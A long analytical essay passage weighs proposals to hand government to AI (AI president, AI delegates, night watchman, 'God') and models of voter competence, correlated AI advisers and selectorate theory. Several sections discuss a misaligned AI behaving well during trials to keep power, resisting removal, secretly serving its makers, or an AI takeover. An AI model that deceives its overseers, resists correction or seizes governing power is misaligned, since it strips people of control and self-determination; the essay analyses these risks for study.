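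Someone who accepts this whole description has little reason to vote for anyone else, unless they think that humans should hold the office as a matter of principle. But the description doesn't explain how voters would know it was true. The proposal would solve the problem of politicians' bad character, but voters would be as gullible as before. If propaganda can persuade people to elect a corrupt human, it can also persuade them to elect a corrupt AI, or one with secret instructions from its manufacturer.

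Voters would choose an AI president and could remove it if elections continued. Albania has already given an AI system the title of minister, but an AI president would have far more influence over whether people could judge it fairly. It could explain away its failures more convincingly than any human opponent could criticise them. Voters would therefore have to judge it mainly by how their lives were going, and someone other than the president would need to collect the statistics.

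### A parliament of AI delegates

The third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", addresses a problem that "President Claude" does not. Elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, but citizens who vote directly on laws often lack the time or knowledge to do it well. Alexander's example is California, where interest groups try to persuade voters to approve misleading measures. He imagines an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, in a clause near the end, gives its sponsors $10 billion.

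In the proposed parliament, every citizen has an AI delegate. A citizen might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and listing where their own views differ. The delegate votes as the citizen would if they were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating. Citizens can overrule their delegate and cast their own vote at any time.

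Negotiation between AI delegates could improve on present referendums because the delegates could amend a measure's wording in an afternoon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that most ballot measures allow only a yes or no vote, so a popular idea can fail over slightly wrong wording and then wait years for another chance.

Of the five proposals, this one leaves ordinary citizens with the most day-to-day power, but it is hard to say what a delegate should do when the citizen is wrong. For example, the voter who wants the 75% tax on machine income does so although a 50% tax would pay every citizen more. The delegate should choose 50% if the voter mainly wants a higher income and 75% if the voter mainly wants to punish the owners, but the voter may never have separated the two aims. A delegate that always follows the voter's stated opinion passes on the voter's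 mistakes, while one that always corrects it is governing in the voter's name.

The right to overrule a delegate helps only people who notice what it is doing. If delegates cast ten thousand votes a year, hardly anyone will check more than a few of them. A company that supplied delegates to most of the population could then tilt many close votes with a bias too small for any one customer to detect. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, which considers a phone that continually votes in its owner's name, also warns that the phone would need very intimate knowledge of its owner and that people might stop arguing with one another about politics. Experiments with AI delegates can test how accurately they predict people's votes, but matching a citizen's present opinion is easier than working out what the citizen would think after a thousand hours of study.

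### A night watchman and a god

Alexander's fourth proposal is the "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does almost nothing else. An AI on this model would prevent wars, coups and attacks by other AIs, and leave other decisions to human governments. It would make up for people's failure to restrain one another, including when rival countries don't disarm because none can trust the others to do the same.

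Voters would still decide most domestic matters, including schools and hospitals, but they could not vote the watchman out, because it could not protect people from a majority that could dismiss it. The results would therefore depend heavily on how the watchman understood its job. If it regarded heavy taxation as theft, it would protect a few owners of machines from a population that had no income except from those taxes. If it counted every serious harm as violence, it could end up like the protective computers in Asimov's story.

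The fifth and strongest proposal is "God". Once people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo quotes this passage and takes this to be Alexander's preferred version. The reasoning is that people may be unable to describe a good future, let alone bring one about, and a much wiser being might see possibilities that nobody would think to ask for.

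Once voters have made that request, they have no guaranteed power. The AI might decide that people do best when they govern themselves and give most decisions back to them, but their democracy would then depend on the AI's permission. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Alexander's condition that "we" be satisfied with the AI's alignment leaves open who "we" are, and a few hundred engineers might be satisfied long before everyone else.

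### The opponents and their missing plan

On 25 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a report by the news site Axios that many inside his company held the view that some decisions should be ceded to superintelligent AI. In a statement that NDTV Profit reprinted in full, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but added that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He argued that the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI.

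Part of the usual case against autocracy would not apply to an AI that wanted only the public's good. It would have no reason to enrich itself or punish people who bring it bad news, as autocrats do. But its subjects might still be unable to remove it, and they might never have given it the right to rule. This is a powerful objection to "God" and to any other AI that rules without elections. It is much weaker against delegates whom citizens can overrule, or against a president who has to stand for re-election.

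Amodei also distinguishes government from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and says he has mixed views on automating tasks. The distinction is hard to maintain inside a government. Drafting a law and advising a minister on which law to draft are both tasks, but a cabinet that automated every such task would have little left to do except give formal approval. Soldiering is another difficult case. Amodei has written that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves, although Anthropic refused to let its existing models control them. That possibility raises the question of whom the weapons would obey, and "Kemalist AI" is one answer.

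In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's earlier writing and the more explicit remarks of other Anthropic leaders suggest support for handover. That may affect whether to trust Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether the argument in the statement is correct.

Other objections concern the status of humans. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and called for technology that gives all humans greater agency. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland gave a religious reason, citing Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. Moore's reason would rule out even a perfect AI government, but only for people who share his faith. Wang's reason is less clear, because greater agency could mean more private freedom or more political control, and a benevolent AI government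 might offer only private freedom.

Wang also did not say what should happen instead. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked governments to step in. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an agreement with China.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, turned this complaint into a general challenge in December 2026. He opposes handover himself, but in *AI #197* he argues that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push towards it and every known alternative looks worse in some way. He adds that ruling out handover is not itself a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested keeping control by having AIs monitor other AIs and ensuring that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz thought well of the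 attempt but pointed out that it would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, which Barak did not know how to impose. The only plan Mowshowitz considers at least as good as handover is not building superintelligence.

If Mowshowitz is right, people who value human control should put most of their effort into preventing superintelligence, because no constitution written afterwards would preserve that control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal along these lines on 30 November. According to the satirical essay *We Did Warn You*, they want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AIs may become relative to people. Such limits would not necessarily prevent full automation, since machines no cleverer than a capable person could still take every job if they were cheap and tireless enough. The case for handing government to AI would then be weaker, because an AI ruler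 would have less advantage over human ones and people could still follow its reasoning.

### Aligned with whom?

Alexander's essay assumes that an aligned AI would serve the public. An online exchange about *Gradual Disempowerment* shows how much depends on this assumption. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, commented on the paper's scenario in which politicians rely on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret laws. He wrote that this seems good if the AI is well aligned, and that it would be bad not to hand control to aligned AIs that were more competent and better motivated than people.

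Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's lead authors, asked whom these AIs would be aligned with. If the US government's systems served the state in general, no human would hold real power, and officials would only approve what the machines proposed. If they served particular people, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects that both the state and its citizens would resist this.

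He thinks the first outcome is more natural, because institutions already shape the people who nominally run them. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the rates and could spend the money. The authority still bears the monarch's title, but the monarch no longer controls the rates or how the money is spent.

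Davidson was not convinced. He asked why the humans in charge would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Another participant objected to the example of the monarchy because the history of English and French kings looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a quiet, gradual loss of power. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to monarchs who resisted.

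Davidson's claim is hard to reject if "aligned" means that an AI reliably serves the interests of all citizens. But Kulveit used the word in a more ordinary sense, to describe an AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between instructions reasonably well. Engineers could succeed completely at alignment in this sense and still leave the public with no power.

His two cases also leave out an intermediate one. A constitution could require government AIs to carry out whatever voters decide through a fixed procedure, and to refuse orders from anyone who tries to bypass it. Such systems would be aligned with neither the president nor the state's institutional interests. They would still have to interpret the procedure, so the problem of the postponed election would remain. Someone would also have to inspect them to confirm that they had these goals.

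### Votes for AIs

In an interview about *Liberalism Forever*, which Forethought published, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose giving the vote to AIs that have values of their own, so that humans share power with AIs instead of handing it all to one trusted system. They concede that AGI weakens the case for democracy based on what voters know, since a machine might know more than all the voters together. But they think the case based on incentives survives, because leaders who need support from many voters have to serve many interests, and elections make it harder for a government to break its promises once it has power.

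Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal to let AIs vote, nobody would have to certify a single AI as fit to rule, because others could outvote mistaken or selfish AIs. AI citizens would also have less reason to rebel, because they could wait for the next election, as losing parties do. Unlike Alexander's ideal AI president, which has no wants of its own, these AIs would need wants of their own to count as voters.

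The obvious difficulty with giving AIs the vote is that they can be copied. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and admits one million AIs, whose number doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 million AIs. A Forethought reader also feared that the powerful would manufacture voters, and pointed out that developers can rewrite an AI's whole mind, which nobody can yet do to a human. The reader also objected to a parliament of several AI models, because a conspiracy could manipulate all of them.

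Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' combined share of the vote, but a united bloc of AIs could still decide elections under such a cap. If AIs held 20% of the votes and all voted the same way, their side would need just over 37.5% of the human vote to win a majority. The cap also would not stop one company from filling the AI share with copies of its own models, so each developer or family of models would need a limit too.

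Goldstein and Salib's rule against votes for AIs that merely follow their owners' orders would be hard to apply. A company could train an AI to believe sincerely in low taxes on AI companies. The AI would then be voting for its own values, but the company would get the same vote it would have ordered. Developers would have more control over an AI's politics than parents have over their children's, since parents can't specify a child's opinions in advance and then produce a million identical children. An independent body might have to inspect how developers formed each AI's values before the AI could register to vote, and people would compete to control that body.

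### How sure would people need to be?

An example with invented numbers shows how confident people would need to be in an AI's alignment to justify handing it government. Suppose that, on a scale of how well a society does, human rule scores 60, rule by an AI aligned with the public's interests scores 90, and rule by a misaligned AI scores 0. If the AI is aligned with probability *p*, handover scores 90*p* on average, which is more than 60 only if *p* is above two thirds.

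Now suppose people could undo a failed trial and end up with 50, having lost 10 to the disruption. Handover is then better if 90*p* + 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 60, so *p* only has to be above one quarter. Someone who thinks the AI has an even chance of being aligned should refuse a permanent handover but accept a reversible one.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). That estimate falls between these two thresholds. It can't be used directly as *p*, because a takeover by AIs that nobody chose is different from a handover to a system that people have tested. Still, it suggests that a rushed, irreversible handover would be a bad bet even with a prize as large as the one in this example.

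People would most need to remove an AI government if it were misaligned, but that is also when removal would be hardest, because a misaligned AI has strong reason to resist it. An AI government could serve a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to renew it. But people could not rely on the vote if the AI also ran the army, the data centres and the vote count. If people could undo a failed trial only half the time, and were otherwise left with an outcome valued at 0, the threshold would rise from 25% to about 54%. Limiting what the AI does at first is one way to improve the odds. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends that AIs in control begin with minimal goals and conservative means, since they will not be aligned in every situation. Projects such as expansion into space would wait until the AIs understood human values better.

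A successful trial may also be weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Suppose people initially think an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI would certainly behave well during the trial, and a misaligned one would do so 80% of the time to keep its position. Good behaviour then raises the probability of alignment only to about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Good behaviour in tests that a misaligned AI could not recognise as tests would be much stronger evidence.

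Waiting can be better than either option, even when an immediate handover has a higher expected value than human rule. At *p* = 70%, an irreversible handover has an expected value of 63, compared with 60 for human rule. If a delay would reveal for certain whether the AI was aligned, people could hand over power only if it was, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60, or 81, minus any losses from the delay. Supporters of an early handover therefore have to show that waiting would cause large losses or that it would teach people little.

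The calculation does not count legitimacy separately. People who value choosing their government might score even the best AI rule 15 points lower, which would raise the threshold for a permanent handover to 80%. Others would reject treating legitimacy as a deduction from a score. If a company installed an AI government without asking anyone, many people would think it had wronged them even if the AI governed well. A referendum would help, but the losing side and later generations would still be bound by a choice they had not made, and if the handover were permanent they could never reverse it.

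Rule by a small human group is also missing, and including it could change the answer in either direction. Alexander's case for loyal AI soldiers depends on the fear that human rule will not stay democratic once machines have replaced workers and soldiers. If there were a 40% chance that human rule would become an oligarchy worth 10, it would be worth 40 on average, and the threshold for a permanent handover would fall to about 44%.

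But a small group could also take power through the handover itself. An AI might have a 60% chance of serving the public, a 20% chance of secretly serving its makers and a 20% chance of serving nobody. If these outcomes are worth 90, 10 and 0, handover is worth 56, less than the original 60 for human rule. Someone who counted obedience to the makers as alignment would put the chance of success at 80% and the value of handover at 72, and would hand over power by mistake.

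## Mathematical models of how well voters judge

The case for or against handing government to AI depends partly on how well human rule would do, and the score of 60 used for it above was invented. A real estimate would need some account of how often voters pick the better option, which mathematicians and economists have modelled since the eighteenth century. Their models show which features of an electorate matter most, though they can't supply the score itself. Several of those features would change if nobody worked.

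### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same probability of picking the correct option, and that probability is above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

If 10,001 people vote on whether a 50% or a 75% tax on machine income would pay each citizen more, and each is right 51% of the time, about 5,101 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or 50. A majority needs 5,001, which is two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, because a large number of voters magnifies a slight tendency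 to be wrong as much as a slight tendency to be right.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer a big electorate to a small, skilled one. The majority of a council of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time would also be right about 98% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Which tax rate raises more revenue is such a question. Whether to share the proceeds with poorer countries is one only if there is a standard for whose interests count.

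The least realistic assumption is that voters judge independently. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't stop them from reading the same misleading report. The encyclopedia describes a more plausible version of the theorem, in which voters are usually better than chance but do worse than chance when the shared evidence misleads them. A huge electorate is then right about as often as the evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence is misleading in 15% of elections, an electorate of a hundred million will be wrong about 15% of the time, and adding another hundred million voters won't reduce that rate.

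### One adviser for many voters

If 1,000 of the 10,001 voters follow a single AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. Among the other 9,001 voters, the correct option leads by about 180 votes on average, and the lead rarely differs from that average by more than 200. The adviser's 1,000 followers can outvote a lead of that size, so the majority chooses whichever option the adviser recommends.

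Each of the 1,000 followers is now a much better judge, and the average voter's accuracy has risen from 51% to about 55%. The majority is still right less often than before, because the followers all make their mistakes at the same time. If only about 55 people had followed the adviser, the majority's accuracy would have improved to nearly 99%, because a bloc of that size gives the adviser roughly the weight that its accuracy warrants.

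*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general limit for models in which every voter copies one opinion leader with some fixed probability. Let *d* be the average voter's probability of choosing the correct option when thinking alone, minus the probability of choosing the wrong one. A large enough electorate is almost certain to be right, however bad the leader, as long as the probability of copying stays below *d*/(1 + *d*). This limit is about 2% if voters thinking alone are right 51% of the time (*d* = 0.02), and about 17% if they are right 60% of the time. Voters could easily copy a popular AI system more often than either limit allows.

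Whether heavy reliance on one adviser is bad therefore depends on how well the electorate would have done without it. The electorate whose voters are each right 49% of the time would go from 2% accuracy to 90% if 1,000 of those voters followed the same adviser. But anyone who could secretly alter the adviser could then choose the winner. How voters use the advice also matters. Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that opinion leaders do not automatically destroy independence. Voters still contribute some judgement of their own if they weigh advice against what they know instead of simply copying it.

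Having more advisers would help if they made independent mistakes. If the 1,000 followers were split equally among five such AI systems, each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be no more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared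 with 33% for random guessing.

Correlation on this scale limits how accurate a group of advisers can be, however large the group. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers AI agents that are each right 80% of the time. Given the correlations measured between openly available models from different families, even an infinitely large committee would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error, so it would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time.

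Voters would also find it hard to interpret the answers of a panel of advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. A campaign could present this dissent as a serious split among experts. Agreement can also mislead voters, because advisers with similar training will sometimes all give the same wrong answer.

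### Does variety beat ability?

If people err in different ways from machines, their judgement may be worth having even when each person is the weaker judge. Hong and Page (2004) made a well-known argument for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In one of their computer models, problem solvers look for the highest of many numbers arranged in a ring. Each has a short list of step sizes, tries them in turn, and stops when none leads to a higher number. A teammate then carries on from there. Teams picked at random often beat teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers use similar steps and get stuck in the same places.

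The political theorist Hélène Landemore turned this into a defence of democracy. In *Why the Many*, she argues that including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking, so the many can be expected to be smarter than the few. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), which disputes this claim, points out that her book *Democratic Reason* applies it even when the few are a council of experts or the alternative is a benevolent dictator.

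The mathematics is a weak basis for such a broad claim. Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's proof is fundamentally flawed. Their theorem assumes that whenever a team is stuck short of the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it. It also assumes a pool so large that the best performers are nearly identical. Under these assumptions, a diverse team is almost certain to outperform a team of the best performers. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticises Landemore's use of the theorem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reran the computer models, is milder. It accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

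The searchers in the ring also share a goal, since they agree about which numbers are higher. Voters who disagree about whether foreigners or digital minds matter have no such shared goal, and adding more of them to a discussion may produce a stalemate. The jury theorem still supports a more modest point, that a judge who makes different mistakes is worth having. This is a reason for people to form their own opinions before consulting a machine, but it doesn't establish that the public would judge better than a very capable AI.

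### A motive worth two cents

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why most voters might not make the effort to form an opinion. His explanation was rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because one vote almost never decides an election. A voter who studies tax policy does all the work, but can benefit from it only if the election would be tied without their vote.

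A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election in a large country. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance for the 2008 American presidential election, using state polls from a week before. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In the states where a vote mattered most, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

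People whose whole income came from the state would have hardly any more selfish reason to study politics than people with wages. Suppose a citizen without wages would lose $1 million over a lifetime if the wrong party won. If one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for the right party is worth $1,000,000 ÷ 60,000,000 to that citizen, or less than two cents. In New Mexico, where the chance was 1 in 10 million, it would have been worth ten cents. A weekend of reading might make the citizen somewhat more likely to pick the right party, but it would be worth less than the vote itself.

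A vote is worth more to someone who cares about other people, because the benefits add up across the population. If the better party would make each of 300 million citizens $1,000 better off, the total is $300 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $5,000. Someone who cared about a stranger's dollar only one hundredth as much as their own would still value the vote at about $50. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), argues more generally that unless an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to matter but also means that more people benefit, and the two effects roughly cancel.

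Full automation would make everybody's income depend on policy, which would add a few cents to a voter's selfish motive to learn and could add thousands of dollars to the altruistic one. How much voters learn may therefore depend on how much they care about one another, so knowledge and values, though separate parts of electorate quality, would tend to rise or fall together. Altruistic voters still need knowledge, because voting for the wrong party does as much expected harm as voting for the right one does good.

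### Systematic bias and rule by the knowledgeable

Voters' ignorance may do little harm if it is random. Suppose 1,001 of 10,001 voters know which tax pays more and the other 9,000 choose by tossing a coin. The 9,000 random votes split almost evenly, so the informed minority decides the result correctly nearly every time.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors do not cancel in this way. If the 9,000 uninformed voters in the example are right only 40% of the time, the better tax gets about 4,600 votes and almost always loses. Caplan compared how the American public and professional economists answered the same questions about the economy. The public was more hostile to markets and foreigners, more pessimistic, and more inclined to value jobs for their own sake instead of for what they produce. Differences remained after he adjusted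 for income and political ideology. His explanation extends Downs's. If a vote is worth two cents, voting on a comforting belief costs the voter only two cents, though acting on the same belief in business might be ruinous.

Some of these biases would matter more under full automation. A public that valued jobs for their own sake might ban the machines that supplied its income. But people might stop valuing jobs this way once nobody needed one to live.

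Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023), in *No-Bullshit Democracy*, reply that experts, Caplan included, are at least as keen as ordinary citizens to seize on convenient facts and explain away awkward ones. This is a good reason not to treat economists as a neutral standard, but it doesn't show that the public was right where the two groups differed. Economists also formed their consensus by studying economies that ran on human labour, so their advantage over the public might shrink in an economy that neither group had seen before. An AI adviser might not correct the public's biases either. Spiro found that the models' forecasting errors varied across topics in much the same way as human errors had before ChatGPT came out, but the comparison covered only five topics, so this is no more than a hint.

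In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens should not have to accept the decisions of an ignorant electorate, just as nobody should have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence. He argues for considering epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. This could mean giving extra votes to people who pass a test, or calculating how the public would have voted if it had been well informed.

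Estlund's objection that educated voters may share hidden biases applies here, and an economic model provides a second objection. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models politicians who choose how much effort to put into good policy and which groups to spend money on. Better-informed voters respond more strongly to both, so giving them extra votes improves policy but also draws spending towards them.

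Suppose half the population has an understanding of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other half 0.4. With equal votes, the more informed half receives twice as much as the less informed half of the spending that politicians can direct at particular groups. If each more informed citizen instead has three times as many votes as each less informed one, average understanding, weighted by votes, rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If policy quality is proportional to the square root of that average, it improves by about 8%. But the more informed half then receives six times as much targeted spending as the less informed half, whose payments fall by more than 50%.

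In Bonomi's model, giving informed people extra votes is worthwhile only if voters' understanding improves policy enough, relative to the share of public services that politicians can target. Otherwise the best rule gives informed people fewer votes than others. A fully automated state might spend most of its budget on payments to individuals, which are easy to target, so the extra votes Brennan proposes would be more dangerous there than they are today.

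A capable AI would score higher than Brennan's voters on any test of economics or law they had to pass. His argument for rule by the knowledgeable therefore supports rule by machines at least as well as rule by graduates, and it then faces the problem of confirming whose interests the machines serve. A graduate who scored highly on the test would have no better claim than anyone else to rule over people who could consult the same AI.

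### Throwing out a failing government

Voter ignorance is less of a problem for the error-correction defence of democracy, which Karl Popper set out in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The political scientist Adam Przeworski adds that losing parties accept defeat because they expect other chances to win, so every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib use the error-correction defence to answer Downs, since even a citizen who has never read about taxation can help vote out a failing government. This is called retrospective voting, which means judging a government by how things have gone rather than by its proposed policies.

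In a simple model with invented numbers, half of all new governments are good and half are bad, and voters can't tell which in advance. At the end of each term they remove a bad government 80% of the time and mistakenly remove a good one 20% of the time. A good government is therefore replaced by a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and a bad one by a good one with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. In the long run the country has a good government 80% of the time, even though its voters choose new governments no better than chance.

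This protection weakens when the effects of government are delayed. If each government's effects appear only in the following term, and voters attribute them to whoever is then in office, the share of good government in the model falls to about 68%. Voters remove some good governments for their predecessors' mistakes and keep some bad ones because of their predecessors' successes. If the harm stays hidden, voters remove good and bad governments equally often, and the share falls to 50%.

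Full automation could hide a lot of harm from voters. If machines made the economy grow by 20% a year and a corrupt government wasted half of that growth, citizens would still get 10% richer every year and might re-elect the government out of gratitude. They could discover the waste by comparing themselves with a better-run neighbouring country, but only if there were one and they could trust the figures. Harm to people abroad or to digital minds might never show up in voters' own lives.

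Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Suppose each term under a bad government brings a 5% chance of a permanent disaster, such as a coup by machine soldiers. Over 50 terms, the chance of disaster is close to 40% even if voters correct most of their mistakes, compared with roughly 70% if new governments come in at random every term. Voting out a bad government after a permanent disaster can't undo the harm, so voters would have to reward governments for preventing things that had not happened yet. Some evidence suggests that voters neglect preparation even for ordinary disasters.

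The error-correction defence is strongest for visible, frequent and reversible policies such as monthly payments, where people with no wages would be most exposed. It also requires less from voters than any other model here. It helps little with irreversible choices, such as permanently handing government over to AI, because it relies on voters being able to change their minds afterwards.

### What voters would know without work

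Automation would remove lack of time as a common excuse for not following politics. Somebody who gave up a 40-hour week would gain about 2,000 hours a year. But Downs's argument is about reward as well as time, and free time does not make a vote more likely to count. People who enjoyed politics would follow it more closely and know more, but, like sports fans, they might favour their own side.

Schooling might decline. Many people now study to earn more, and learn something about history or statistics along the way. If qualifications no longer raised incomes, fewer people would have a reason to stay in education, and governments that no longer needed skilled workers would have less reason to pay for it. Bonomi cites earlier research that found civic benefits from schooling, so less schooling could also harm voting. Some people would still study for pleasure, and could choose subjects with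 no commercial use.

Easily available AI advice has the opposite effect. If getting a reliable answer about tax policy takes ten seconds instead of ten hours, even a motive worth two cents may be enough to make someone ask, but it won't be enough to make them check the answer or try a second adviser. The most convenient systems would attract the most followers, which again produces an electorate only as accurate as its shared adviser. How much AI advice changes real people's votes has to be measured by experiment.

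People would also lose whatever they now learn about public affairs by working, and Bonomi models this loss. In the model, each worker divides a fixed amount of knowledge among several fields. Specialists put all of theirs into one field and do narrow jobs efficiently, while coordinators spread theirs more widely and make the specialists' work fit together. At a port, for example, a customs officer knows about inspections and a terminal operator knows about unloading ships, but someone else has to understand how inspections, berths and railways affect one another.

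In the model, voters use this knowledge to judge policies in elections. Expertise in one field can't make up for a gap in another, so only people with broad knowledge can judge a policy that cuts across fields, such as a plan to expand the port. Two candidates decide how much effort to put into their policies, and voters who understand less are worse at seeing the difference. If one candidate has made twice the effort of the other, a voter with the maximum understanding of 1 supports that candidate 67% of the time, compared with 52% for a voter with an understanding of 0.1. When average understanding falls, good policy wins fewer votes, so both candidates make less effort.

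Employers pay for knowledge that helps production and have no reason to pay for its effect on elections. In Bonomi's example with three equally important fields, the cheapest way to organise production makes 48% of workers specialists in one field, 36% coordinators of two and 16% coordinators of all three. Only the last group can properly judge a policy that draws on all three fields.

Suppose AI takes over work that used 16% of all labour. If it replaces specialists, and they move into the remaining jobs in the usual proportions, the share of workers who understand all three fields rises from 16% to about 19%. If it replaces the broadest coordinators instead, that share falls to zero. Output rises by 19% either way. Bonomi shows that firms will automate coordination first if doing so saves them even slightly more labour, although society would be better off if they started with the specialists.

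The calculation assumes that every displaced worker finds another job, so Bonomi's model describes a partly automated economy and can't be applied directly to one in which human work has almost no market value. The model also leaves out what people learn about policy outside work, from school, news, family life and dealing with public services. If people learned about policy only at work, and nobody worked, voters would choose at random and candidates would make no effort.

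The evidence suggests that work adds only modestly to what voters know about policy. In a Dutch survey, Bonomi found that people answered questions about family policy slightly better when the questions were close to their occupational knowledge. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with 1.6 percentage points more correct answers, compared with an average of 49%. In a European Central Bank survey, workers who supervised a team or helped with strategy scored 2.6 points higher for each of these duties on questions about inflation and the bank's role. When Bonomi compared the same workers in years with different duties, the gap shrank to 1.3 points. None of these figures establishes that the work caused the knowledge. They also measure only factual answers, so they may miss a coordinator's intuitive sense of how large organisations go wrong.

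Full automation would also remove the main drawback of a broader education. In Bonomi's model, teaching a customs officer about railways makes voters wiser but production less efficient, because the officer has less room for knowledge of customs. Once machines do the customs work, a country loses almost no output by teaching everyone how its economy and government fit together. Individuals would still gain almost nothing from voting better themselves, so the country would probably have to pay for this education collectively, and voters would have to decide to do so before they had received it.

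## Mathematical models of what majorities get from government

Even voters who judge perfectly gain little if the government has no reason to do what they want. Several models assume that most people pursue their own interests and describe when leaders and owners of wealth would have such a reason. The models also help identify which of these reasons would disappear if nobody worked.

### The price of loyalty

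Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. To do so, a leader needs the support of a group called the winning coalition. Its members come from the selectorate, which is everyone with some real say in choosing the leader. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly half of it. A dictator may need the support of only a few hundred officers and officials.

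The leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean air. Suppose a budget of $1 billion could buy a public good worth $500 to each resident. A leader with 1,000 essential supporters could instead give each $1 million in cash, which they would much prefer. A leader with 5 million essential supporters could give each only $200, so the public good is the better way to keep them loyal. The two options are equally attractive at 2 million essential supporters.

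If the country has 10 million residents, the public good is worth $5 billion in total. The leader with 1,000 supporters gives up that benefit to hand out $1 billion, despite being no greedier than the other leader.

In practice, leaders rarely have to spend the whole budget on their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, assume that a rival can offer supporters more this year but can't promise to keep them afterwards, because every new leader eventually settles on personal favourites. A supporter who defects has a chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition equal to the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

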